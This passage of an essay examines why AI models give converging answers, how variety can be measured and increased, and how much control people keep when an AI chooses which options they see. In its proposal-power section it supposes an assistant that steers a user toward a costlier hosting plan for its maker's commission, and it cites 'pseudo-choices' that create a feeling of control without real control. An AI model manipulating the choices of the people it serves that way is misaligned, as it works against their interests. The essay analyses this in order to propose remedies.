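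Nobody had asked these models for variety, and someone who needs one valid colouring loses nothing by always getting the same one. The results show what a tool gets by repeating a request, as many tools do to fill a panel of suggestions, but not what it could get by asking for a varied set.

AI models give less varied answers than people do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one thing from each of 96 categories. For a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak", while 31% of people in an older study named oak first. Over the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The comparison is rough, because the people were American students around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could. Parikh also found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist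 with successive releases, while several recent Claude models became less so.

### Asking another developer's model

Parikh's models came from more than twenty developers, so a person who asks three assistants to name a tree will probably get "oak" from all three, even if different developers made them. The less common answers are also similar. When a model names a condiment other than ketchup, it names mustard 91% of the time.

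In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found something similar in longer answers. They compared answers using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers to the same request from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When one model answered a request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

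These numbers are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label 750 metaphors for time by their content, and 80.5% included a river. But people have compared time to a river since ancient times, and neither team had a reliable sample of people's answers for comparison.

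A second model can still help. On d'Aliberti and colleagues' problems, different models found different solutions, so two models together covered more than either did alone. Perhaps models agree on trees because English text mentions oaks so often, and differ on network colourings because no particular colouring is well known. If so, a model from a second developer is more useful for an unfamiliar puzzle than for a login function, where it will probably suggest a password check just as the first model did. The second model may also be weaker, which would lower the average quality of the set.

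### Four ways to measure difference

The simplest measures compare wording, for example by counting distinct phrases, and they can be badly wrong about how much proposals differ in meaning. One version of Olmo 3 learned to say much the same thing in many ways. On creative writing, its score on Karouzos and colleagues' measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

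Embeddings capture meaning better but are still affected by style. In a pilot test by Parikh, ernie-4.5 scored as the most unusual model because its answers were wordy and formatted differently. When it had to answer in one word, it was more conformist than most. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling images, one embedding measure of variety across all the models nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could easily be chance.

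A tool can compare programs by running them on the same inputs. This catches functions that look different but do the same thing, but it can miss differences that matter. For example, a login function that scrambles passwords with SHA-256 and one that uses scrypt both accept the right password and reject the wrong one, but scrypt makes the passwords harder to recover if someone steals the password file.

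What the person cares about is the consequences. Suppose she asks for a way to help visitors who have forgotten their passwords, and the assistant offers three plans:

- "Send the visitor a secure link to a page where they can choose a new password."
- "Generate a six-digit code, deliver it to the visitor's inbox and ask them to type it in."
- "Issue a temporary password by email that expires after the first login."

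The plans differ in wording, meaning and how the program behaves. But if many of her visitors signed up years ago with a work address they no longer have, all three plans fail for the same people. In the earlier statistical model, the correlation between the plans would be close to 1 for this purpose. Sending a code to the visitor's phone might be a worse plan on average, but it could work when the others don't.

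### Raising the temperature

The most direct way to get variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's probabilities more even. When applied to whole answers, a temperature of T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 2, the emailed link in the table rises from 0.8% to 6.5%, and the password check falls from 93% to 72%.

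However, temperature works on one token at a time, and raising it makes mistakes more likely along with good alternatives. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that a few sensible tokens usually have most of the probability, followed by a long tail of valid and invalid tokens. Each invalid token is unlikely, but there are so many that a higher temperature greatly raises their combined probability. The errors also add up over a long answer. If each token in a 200-token program has a 1% chance of ruining it, about 87% of such programs will be ruined.

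Cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens helps only partly, because it removes good tokens too. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues removed just the invalid tokens from the first two steps, variety in meaning reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off. The results varied a lot between requests, but they suggest that the model has alternatives that temperature can't bring out without also letting in invalid tokens. Many tools can't rely on temperature anyway. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models showed no change in how much their answers varied, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

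### Asking for a set

A tool can instead ask for several answers in one reply. The model then writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, and a list of five jokes typically contains five different ones. Verbalized sampling, the method Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper is named after, also asks for each answer's probability. The table shows the average variety in meaning for several models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

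| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers in one reply | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, asking for a plain list raised the score from 1.83 to 2.93, and asking for probabilities too raised it only to 3.01. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in asking for them when a question has many answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possibilities with a plain request and 87% when it also had to give probabilities.

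Asking for a list seems to lower quality only modestly. *Verbalized Sampling* found that both kinds of list lowered writing quality somewhat, but less for larger models, and that a version in which the model reasoned first avoided most of the loss. Very long lists lower quality more.

Asking for answers one at a time, with the earlier ones kept in the conversation, also works well, though the person has to wait for each answer. In the NoveltyBench tests, this made the answers of three leading models of the time roughly as varied as those of eight human writers. Telling the models to be original had little effect. Asking for something unusual can also produce a new cliché: when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

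### Naming the dimensions first

A tool can leave less to the model by setting in advance how the answers should differ, as Luminate does with genre and setting. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each. On a set of questions with several valid answers, it covered up to five times as many of them. For code, *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) has a model list distinct algorithms and then write a program for each. This produced more varied programs than repeated requests did, and at least one correct program on more tasks.

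If a tool picks the values at random, an ordinary program should do the picking, because models are bad at it. *SimpleStrat* reports that a model asked to play rock, paper, scissors chose "rock" 99 times out of 100. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* works around this by having the model write a random string of characters and derive its choice from that.

Naming dimensions may lead the tool to include a proposal only because the scheme requires it. If it must show login designs with low, medium and high security, one of the three will be insecure. A badly chosen dimension, like gender in the question about Peruvian food, wastes every proposal used to cover it.

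### Training for variety

Developers can also try to prevent the collapse. d'Aliberti and colleagues' method, Re:Max, saves one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally, so the model practises a solution it found once as much as one it found a thousand times. In their tests, this improved both accuracy and variety. But the models were small, and the method needs a program that can check whether two solutions are really different. Such a program is feasible for colourings but much harder to write for login designs. Two other methods, *PRISM* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), train models so that users can control how varied the answers are.

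Skipping the training that narrows a model's range of outputs preserves variety but loses much of the gain in quality. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight to training with automatic rewards kept about 93% of their original variety. But judges preferred their stories to the untrained model's only about half the time, while the fully trained versions won more than 97% of such comparisons.

### Generating many and keeping a few

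Another approach is to generate many candidates, remove near-duplicates and pick a varied few, for example with the greedy method described earlier. This takes more computing time but no more reading time. But it can't pick a proposal the model didn't produce. With the probabilities in the table, there is only about a 32% chance that 50 requests will produce an emailed link.

Choosing proposals for their differences also tends to select mistakes, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues separated variety among correct answers from variety among wrong ones on several tasks. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the variety that training removed was among correct answers, and most of the rest was among wrong ones. A tool should therefore test its proposals first and compare only those that pass.

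Whether training appears to increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers can depend on whether bad answers are counted. Suppose an untrained model writes ten programs, and three work, each in a different way. A trained model writes ten that all work, but in only four different ways. The trained model repeats itself more but offers one more usable alternative. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found this pattern in real programs. Training on preferences produced more duplicates among the good programs, but it also produced enough additional good programs that the number of different good ones rose.

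For a tool that shows three proposals, the most promising approach is probably to have the model list different designs, write several versions of each, test them all and show the best version of each design. Some evidence supports each step, but researchers have mostly tested the steps separately, and mostly with automatic scores.

### Whether the extra options matter to users

The best evidence about options that people want comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that reflected different values. For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a secular answer or one that draws on their faith. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of those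 preferences.

Showing four answers from the same model didn't solve this. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none put security ahead of self-expression. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then asked each model for four responses "that represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that put security first rose from 30% to 53%.

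This is a better test than a similarity score because it checks whether the set contains what people want. But a model did the checking, with an accuracy of 80 to 91%, and survey respondents chose from answers the researchers had prepared, not from the new sets. An answer can also express someone's values and still be too vague or clumsy for them to use.

To show that a method adds useful options, researchers would have to give its sets of proposals to people with different needs and count how many find one that works for them. Suppose a set of three password checks gives 630 of 1,000 website owners a function that works on their site, and a varied set does so for 740. If another method doubled the diversity score but still served only 630, the owners would have more to read, but no more of them would have a function that works.

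## What counts as control when the AI composes the set

Even when a tool gives 740 of 1,000 website owners a login function they can use, it has determined which functions they could choose from. *Felt control* is how much control people report having, and *effective control* is how much the outcome changes when their goals change. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Economists and philosophers tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives long before AI tools composed such sets.

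### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that three plausible assumptions leave no alternative to it:

- *No choice:* all sets with a single option give the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- *More is better:* two different options give more freedom than one of them alone.
- *Independence:* adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

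To see why, we can compare a set containing a password check and an emailed link with one containing a fingerprint scan and a sign-in through another account. By the no-choice assumption, the password check alone gives as much freedom as the fingerprint scan alone. Adding the emailed link to both keeps them equal, so password and link equal fingerprint and link. The link alone also equals the account sign-in alone, and adding the fingerprint scan to both shows that fingerprint and link equal fingerprint and account sign-in. The two original pairs are therefore equal. By the same reasoning, all sets of three are equal, and the other two assumptions then rank every set of three above every set of two.

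By this measure, ten password checks that differ only in their variable names give more freedom than three different designs. The mistake comes from the independence axiom. A set containing only a password check gives as much freedom as a set containing only an emailed link, since neither offers a choice. Under independence, adding a second, nearly identical password check to each set keeps them equal, so two password checks give as much freedom as a password check and an emailed link. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule naive.

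*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) reviews the objections. Amartya Sen rejected the no-choice assumption, which holds that all sets with only one option offer equal freedom, because it leaves out what people want. He argued that someone who wants to walk home has more freedom if she may only walk than if she may only hop on one leg.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed counting an option only if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would like it best. This rule also conflicts with the no-choice assumption. Suppose every reasonable programmer prefers a secure login function to one that leaks passwords. Under the rule, showing a programmer both functions gives her as much freedom as showing only the secure one, and more than showing only the leaky one. So a single good proposal must give more freedom than a single bad one, and the quality of the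 AI's pre-selection matters even when it shows only one proposal.

Sugden later pointed out that someone with three closely matched options has to think hard about which she prefers, but adding a fourth that is obviously better removes the need to think. She gets a better result but exercises less judgement, and philosophers since John Stuart Mill have valued choice partly because it develops judgement. Few people would miss that practice when they need a throwaway script, but a student learning to program might.

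### Counting differences

One solution to near-duplicates is to count the ways in which the options differ. Nehring and Puppe (2002) developed such a measure for animal species in *A Theory of Diversity*. They give each relevant feature a weight, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of the features that at least one member has. Each feature counts once, however many members share it. A whale and a rhinoceros are both mammals, so a set containing both counts "mammal" only once.

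The table applies this to login designs, with made-up weights in brackets.

| Design | Nothing to remember (4) | Works without email (4) | No outside login provider (2) | Value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password check | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Emailed link | Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
| Sign-in through another account | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |

Ten password checks are worth 6, the same as one. A password check and an emailed link are worth 10, because together they have all three features. Adding sign-in through another account to a password check alone raises the value by 4, but adding it to the password check and emailed link together doesn't raise the value.

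In *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe explain why scoring proposals by how different each pair is, rather than by their features, can go wrong. One such score adds up the differences between all pairs and divides by the number of proposals. If a password check and an emailed link differ by 1, the set scores 0.5. Adding a near-copy of the link raises the score to about 0.67, although the programmer has gained nothing. Researchers on recommender systems often use the average over pairs, which the near-copy lowers from 1 to about 0.67, although the programmer can still choose either of the original proposals.

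Knowing exactly how much each pair of proposals differs may not be enough to tell how diverse the whole set is. For example, three proposals might each have a different two of three equally important features. Any two proposals then cover all three features, and the third adds nothing. In another set, all three proposals share one feature and each has one of its own, so the third does add something. Every pair differs by the same amount in both sets. Nehring and Puppe prove that scores for pairs are a reliable guide to diversity only when features don't overlap in a circle the way they do in the first set.

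The measure still depends on someone choosing the features and weights. If they leave out whether a design works on a shared computer, the tool can't include that in the score. Features that matter a lot to one website owner may be irrelevant to another.

### An adequate range

For the philosopher Joseph Raz, autonomy means being the author of one's own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for it: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

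Raz didn't define an adequate range of options by a number. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines a man trapped in a pit who can decide only things like when to eat and sleep. The man has many choices, but none matters much. Raz also says that choosing among hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice compared with choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Ten near-duplicate proposals are like the identical houses. A tool that lets a programmer pick the colour of the login button but not how the login works limits her as the pit limits the man, though less severely.

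Philosophers disagree about how demanding the standard for a range of options should be. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that we should ask which range is best for people, not just which is adequate. He also thinks some people need access to bad options for their range to be adequate, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz dismisses the value of bad options too quickly. For a tool that has room for only three proposals, aiming for the best range seems right, because each mediocre proposal takes a place that a better one could have.

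Raz was writing about careers, marriages and whole lives, so a poor set of login functions doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy in his sense. His condition of independence is still useful here. It requires that other people don't coerce or manipulate the chooser, and measuring the options alone can't show whether this condition is met.

### Control as information

None of these approaches measures how far a person's goals affect what she ends up with. Information theory offers a way to do this. It treats her choice as a channel from her goal to the outcome and measures how much information gets through, in bits. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The formula is

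control = H(outcome) − H(outcome | goal).

H is uncertainty, calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability p by log₂(1/p) and adding up the results. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is to someone who doesn't know the person's goal. The second is how uncertain the outcome remains once they know the goal.

Suppose a programmer is equally likely to want her login system to be quick to build (A), easy for forgetful visitors (B), hard to attack (C) or usable without email or a phone (D). If the tool shows her ten proposals that all serve A, she ends up with A whatever she wants, so her goal contributes 0 bits of information to the outcome.

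Now suppose the tool shows one proposal each for A, B and C. If she wants D, she rejects them all and the tool installs A by default. She gets A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The uncertainty about the outcome is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits. Her goal determines the outcome, so there is nothing to subtract, and she has 1.5 bits of control.

Mistakes sharply reduce her control. Suppose she ends up with the right option 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, counting A as right when she wants D. The outcome's total uncertainty is 1.54 bits, but 0.92 bits of that come from her errors, so her control falls to 0.62 bits. The table shows what happens if the tool adds a proposal for D and she is equally likely to pick each wrong option.

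| Proposals shown | Bits if she never errs | Bits if she picks each wrong option 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten for A | 0 | 0 |
| One each for A, B and C | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| One each for A, B, C and D | 2 | 0.64 |

The fourth proposal adds half a bit if she never makes mistakes but almost nothing if she does, because it also gives her another way to go wrong. Keeping three proposals and halving her error rate would raise her control to 0.95 bits. In this example, a designer should therefore make the three proposals easier to tell apart before adding a fourth.

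The tool can give her control without showing a long list. If it first asks which of the four goals she has, and then shows one proposal that serves that goal, she has the full 2 bits of control with a single proposal.

### Who does most of the narrowing

We can use the same units to compare the person's choice with the AI's pre-selection. If a tool could produce a million candidates and shows four, it has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 250,000, or about 18 bits. The person's choice among the four adds at most 2 bits, so by this count the AI does nine-tenths of the narrowing.

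That exaggerates the AI's influence, because part of the narrowing comes from her request. If her description rules out all but one in a thousand candidates, about 10 of the 18 bits come from her. Also, most of the million candidates may be near-duplicates or useless. If they amount to only eight designs that differ in ways she cares about, showing her four removes half, which is 1 bit, and her choice among the four contributes up to 2 bits. So a large number of discarded candidates doesn't by itself mean that she has lost much control.

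The measure also doesn't show whether a person gets what she wants. A tool that always gave her B when she wanted A, and A when she wanted B, would score as well as one that gave her what she wanted, because her goal would still determine the outcome. Designers therefore also need to check how often people get what they want. The measure ignores how important a choice is, too. Picking one of four button colours can carry 2 bits, while deciding whether to store passwords safely carries at most 1.

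Unusual goals also get little weight. If 97% of people want A and 1% want each of three others, a perfect set gives only 0.24 bits of control. A tool that offers only A loses just those 0.24 bits, although it completely fails the 3% who want something else.

Finally, the measure takes her goals as given, so the score wouldn't show whether an AI had persuaded her to want A before giving it to her. Raz's condition of independence matters here, since achieving goals produced by manipulation isn't enough to put a person in control.

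### The power to propose

Political scientists have studied the influence of whoever decides what others may choose from. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled an official who wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a school budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law sets a fallback budget, which might be last year's budget or zero.

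The same reasoning applies to one person and an AI tool. Suppose a website owner uses an assistant to choose how much hosting to buy, on a scale from 0 to 100. She wants 50, and the further an amount is from 50, the less she likes it. If she rejects every proposal, she stays on her old plan at 20. The assistant's maker earns a commission and would do best if she bought 90.

Her old plan is 30 points from what she wants, so she will accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 points away. The assistant offers 80, and she takes it. (This example assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that people accept a proposal that is exactly as good for them as what they already have.) She is free to refuse, but she ends up with a plan much closer to what the maker wants than to what she wants.

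Offering her more options doesn't necessarily help. If the assistant shows ten plans from 80 to 89, she picks 80 again. Even a set that looks varied can leave her there. Plans at 5, 80 and 95 cover most of the scale, but 80 is still the closest to the 50 she wants. Plans at 25, 50 and 75 would let her choose exactly that. The argument for covering what people might want therefore also applies when the proposer's interests conflict with the chooser's.

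The fallback determines how much power the proposer has.

| Fallback | Highest offer she would accept | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | – | 50 |

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters can be better off if the official may spend a certain amount without asking them. If he can spend 40 without a vote, voters who want 50 will approve at most 60. If he needs their approval for any spending, a rejection leaves the school with nothing, and they will accept nearly any budget to avoid that. Similarly, a tool that asks for permission at every step may give a person little control if nothing works when she says no.

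The model is deliberately simple, with one proposer, one vote and no uncertainty about what anyone wants. Rosenthal (2012) says in *The Setter Model* that it imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A website owner can often ask a rival assistant, which weakens the first one's power over her. The first assistant also may not know that she wants 50, and if it offers 85 by mistake, she will refuse.

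*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to a series of votes in which each proposal that passes becomes the new fallback. In many settings, the proposer gets exactly what she wants whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters look ahead. That result is about groups. One person with steady aims who has reached 80 would refuse to move further from 50, but a team that votes on an AI's proposals one after another might be more vulnerable.

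Proposal power also doesn't require bad intentions. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that higher spending is good for the community. A language model with mode collapse can have much the same effect even if it has no interest in the outcome. If it always suggests a password check, and writing anything else takes the programmer an hour, she will accept the password check unless she prefers another design enough to spend the hour writing it.

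### When people feel in control

The proposer in the model gains nothing by making people feel powerless, and it could easily offer ten plans instead of one. Experiments suggest that even two options can considerably affect how people feel.

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people watch videos of an autonomous delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing at once, and people had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on the group, all six were selectable, or an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. In every round but the last, exactly one action saved the drone, and that action was always selectable. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever people did.

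People who could select only one action felt less autonomous than those in every other group, and the gap grew over time. By the ninth decision, they rated their autonomy at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for people with two or four actions and about 5 for those with six. People with one action also found the task less meaningful than those with two or six did. Having more than two actions made no significant difference to how autonomous people felt.

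Yet the extra actions gave people no useful control. Everyone had the same goal, and every action except one crashed the drone. People with a single action decided faster and saved the drone more often, because the AI had already removed the actions that would crash it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices" that make people feel autonomous without changing anything important.

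The study doesn't show that single proposals are harmless, because its AI was always right. With a less reliable AI, people who had several actions to choose from could have avoided some of its mistakes. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also chose more accurately. This is only a correlation, and seeing what to do may have made people feel more in charge.

In writing, people also prefer having several suggestions, even when they have a more powerful way to steer the AI. In *Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023), 129 people wrote short texts with GPT-3, an early large language model. The editor showed one or three suggestions at a time, and in some versions people could also type an instruction, such as "suggest a place".

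Of those who stated a preference, 75 liked several suggestions better and 23 liked single ones. People felt less in control with single suggestions. Being able to give instructions made them feel they had more influence over the text. It also made them feel more in control, but that increase was not quite statistically significant. They gave instructions for only about a fifth of their requests, and many found doing so distracting or not worth the effort.

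Picking one of three suggestions conveys at most 1.6 bits, while a single word chosen from a thousand equally likely ones could convey 10. In principle, then, people chose the weaker form of control when they picked suggestions instead of writing instructions. This made sense if they didn't know what they wanted to say, since an instruction can only convey a goal the writer already has. The model may also have followed instructions too poorly to make writing them worthwhile. People are now far more used to instructing AI, so their preference may have changed.

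Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, tested a tool in which the AI proposes both the controls and their settings. When a person asks to make a photograph warmer, for example, the tool offers a few sliders already set to suggested values, which the person can move, remove or combine. Twelve people with editing experience worked on one photograph with these AI-composed controls and on another with ordinary manual ones.

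Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the AI-composed controls, and none preferred the manual ones. With the AI-composed controls, participants adjusted settings by hand 26 times a minute, compared with 11 for the manual ones, but rated their control lower, at 5.25 out of 7 compared with 5.83. Participants gave both versions the same rating, 5.83, for how well the final image reflected their intentions.

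Amin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing control over execution from control over framing. Participants could set every slider as they liked, but the AI chose which sliders appeared. One participant said he was more likely to accept a suggestion that fitted the project, even if he wouldn't have thought of it himself. Another admitted that he "used my brain a little less".

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The study had only 12 participants, and the difference in felt control was barely significant (p = 0.046) and came from one of several questions about control. The equal ratings for intentions are also hard to interpret, because the suggestions may have changed what people intended. Someone who comes to like the AI's idea will truthfully say that the image reflects what she wanted.

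Felt control can therefore rise when the extra options are useless, as in the drone study, or fall when people have more to adjust, as in the image-editing study. It can also stay the same while the result improves, as it did for programmers who wrote safer code with HiLDe. None of these studies measured effective control. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign each person one of several goals, record the outcomes and calculate how many bits of information the outcomes carry about the goals.

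### A usable fallback

Improving the fallback has the strongest theoretical and practical support of the remedies. In the hosting example, raising the fallback from 20 to 40 lowers the most the person would accept from 80 to 60. In the example with four goals, a programmer who can easily write the function herself has the full 2 bits of control even if the tool shows her ten versions of A.

Oregon's school budget votes provided a real test. Romer and Rosenthal noted in 1978 that each district's fallback, the budget it got if voters rejected the proposed one, depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so fallbacks varied widely and officials couldn't change them. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal studied what happened after a "safety net" replaced these fallbacks, which had often been very low or zero, in 1987. From then until 1990, a district whose voters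 rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as the year before. This sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

School elections are very different from software, but the lesson probably applies to both. A tool should keep the earlier version working until the person accepts a new one, and leave the manual controls in place. One participant in Amin and colleagues' study said it was important to be able to turn the AI off completely. Being able to refuse gives a person little control when the fallback is as bad as in the drone study, where doing nothing crashed the drone.

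### Adding one's own option

In the model, letting people add an option removes proposal power altogether. The website owner types in 50 and gets 50, whatever the assistant offers. Someone who wants a login system that works without email or a phone can add one to a set that serves only A, B and C, which raises her control from 1.5 bits to 2.

But a person can add only the options she knows about. The programmer who has never heard of logging in by email can't add it, so letting people add options helps least where pre-selection does the most harm. People may also add bad options, as they apparently did in Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment with distorted photographs. Those photographs had right answers, however, and a person's own answer deserves more weight when the question is what she wants.

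### Setting how the proposals differ

A person who can't name a particular option may still know how she wants the options to differ. If the website owner asked for three hosting plans spread evenly across the 0-to-100 scale, she would get offers at about 17, 50 and 83, and any amount she wanted would be within 17 points of one of them. With k evenly spaced offers, the nearest is never more than 50/k points away, even if the assistant's maker would like her to spend more.

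The guarantee takes many more proposals when there is more than one scale, because the combinations multiply, as they did for the headphones. It also applies only to the scales she names, so the proposer still controls everything else. The compromise effect may draw her to the middle offer even if another suits her better. And people may not make the effort, since the writers in Dang and colleagues' study seldom gave instructions and those in the Luminate study rarely arranged stories by dimension.

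A tool could reduce the effort by suggesting dimensions and letting the person change them. Amin and colleagues propose something similar for image editing, but haven't tested it. In their proposal, people could replace the controls the AI picked or ask for a different interpretation of their request. Letting people change the dimensions would return some control over framing, although the AI's suggestions would still affect which dimensions they think of.

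### Seeing what was left out

The last remedy is for the tool to disclose its pre-selection. Nobody can read a million discarded candidates, but the tool could include a short note listing the designs it considered and why it dropped them. For example, it might have left out fingerprint login because some visitors' devices don't support it. A programmer who disagrees, or whose visitors all have new phones, could then ask for fingerprint login.

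But the AI would also write the note, and could leave out the same things again. If the model never generated a proposal for an emailed link, even an honest note about what it discarded won't include one. A random sample of the discarded candidates would at least be harder to slant than a summary. If a fifth of them would have suited the programmer better than anything in the set, a sample of five would include at least one about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), though she would have five more proposals to read.

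Disclosure could also make people feel less in control. Participants in the drone study could see the actions they weren't allowed to choose, which may partly explain why those with one selectable action felt so restricted. A tool that showed only that action might have seemed less restrictive, although it would have left them with the same choice.
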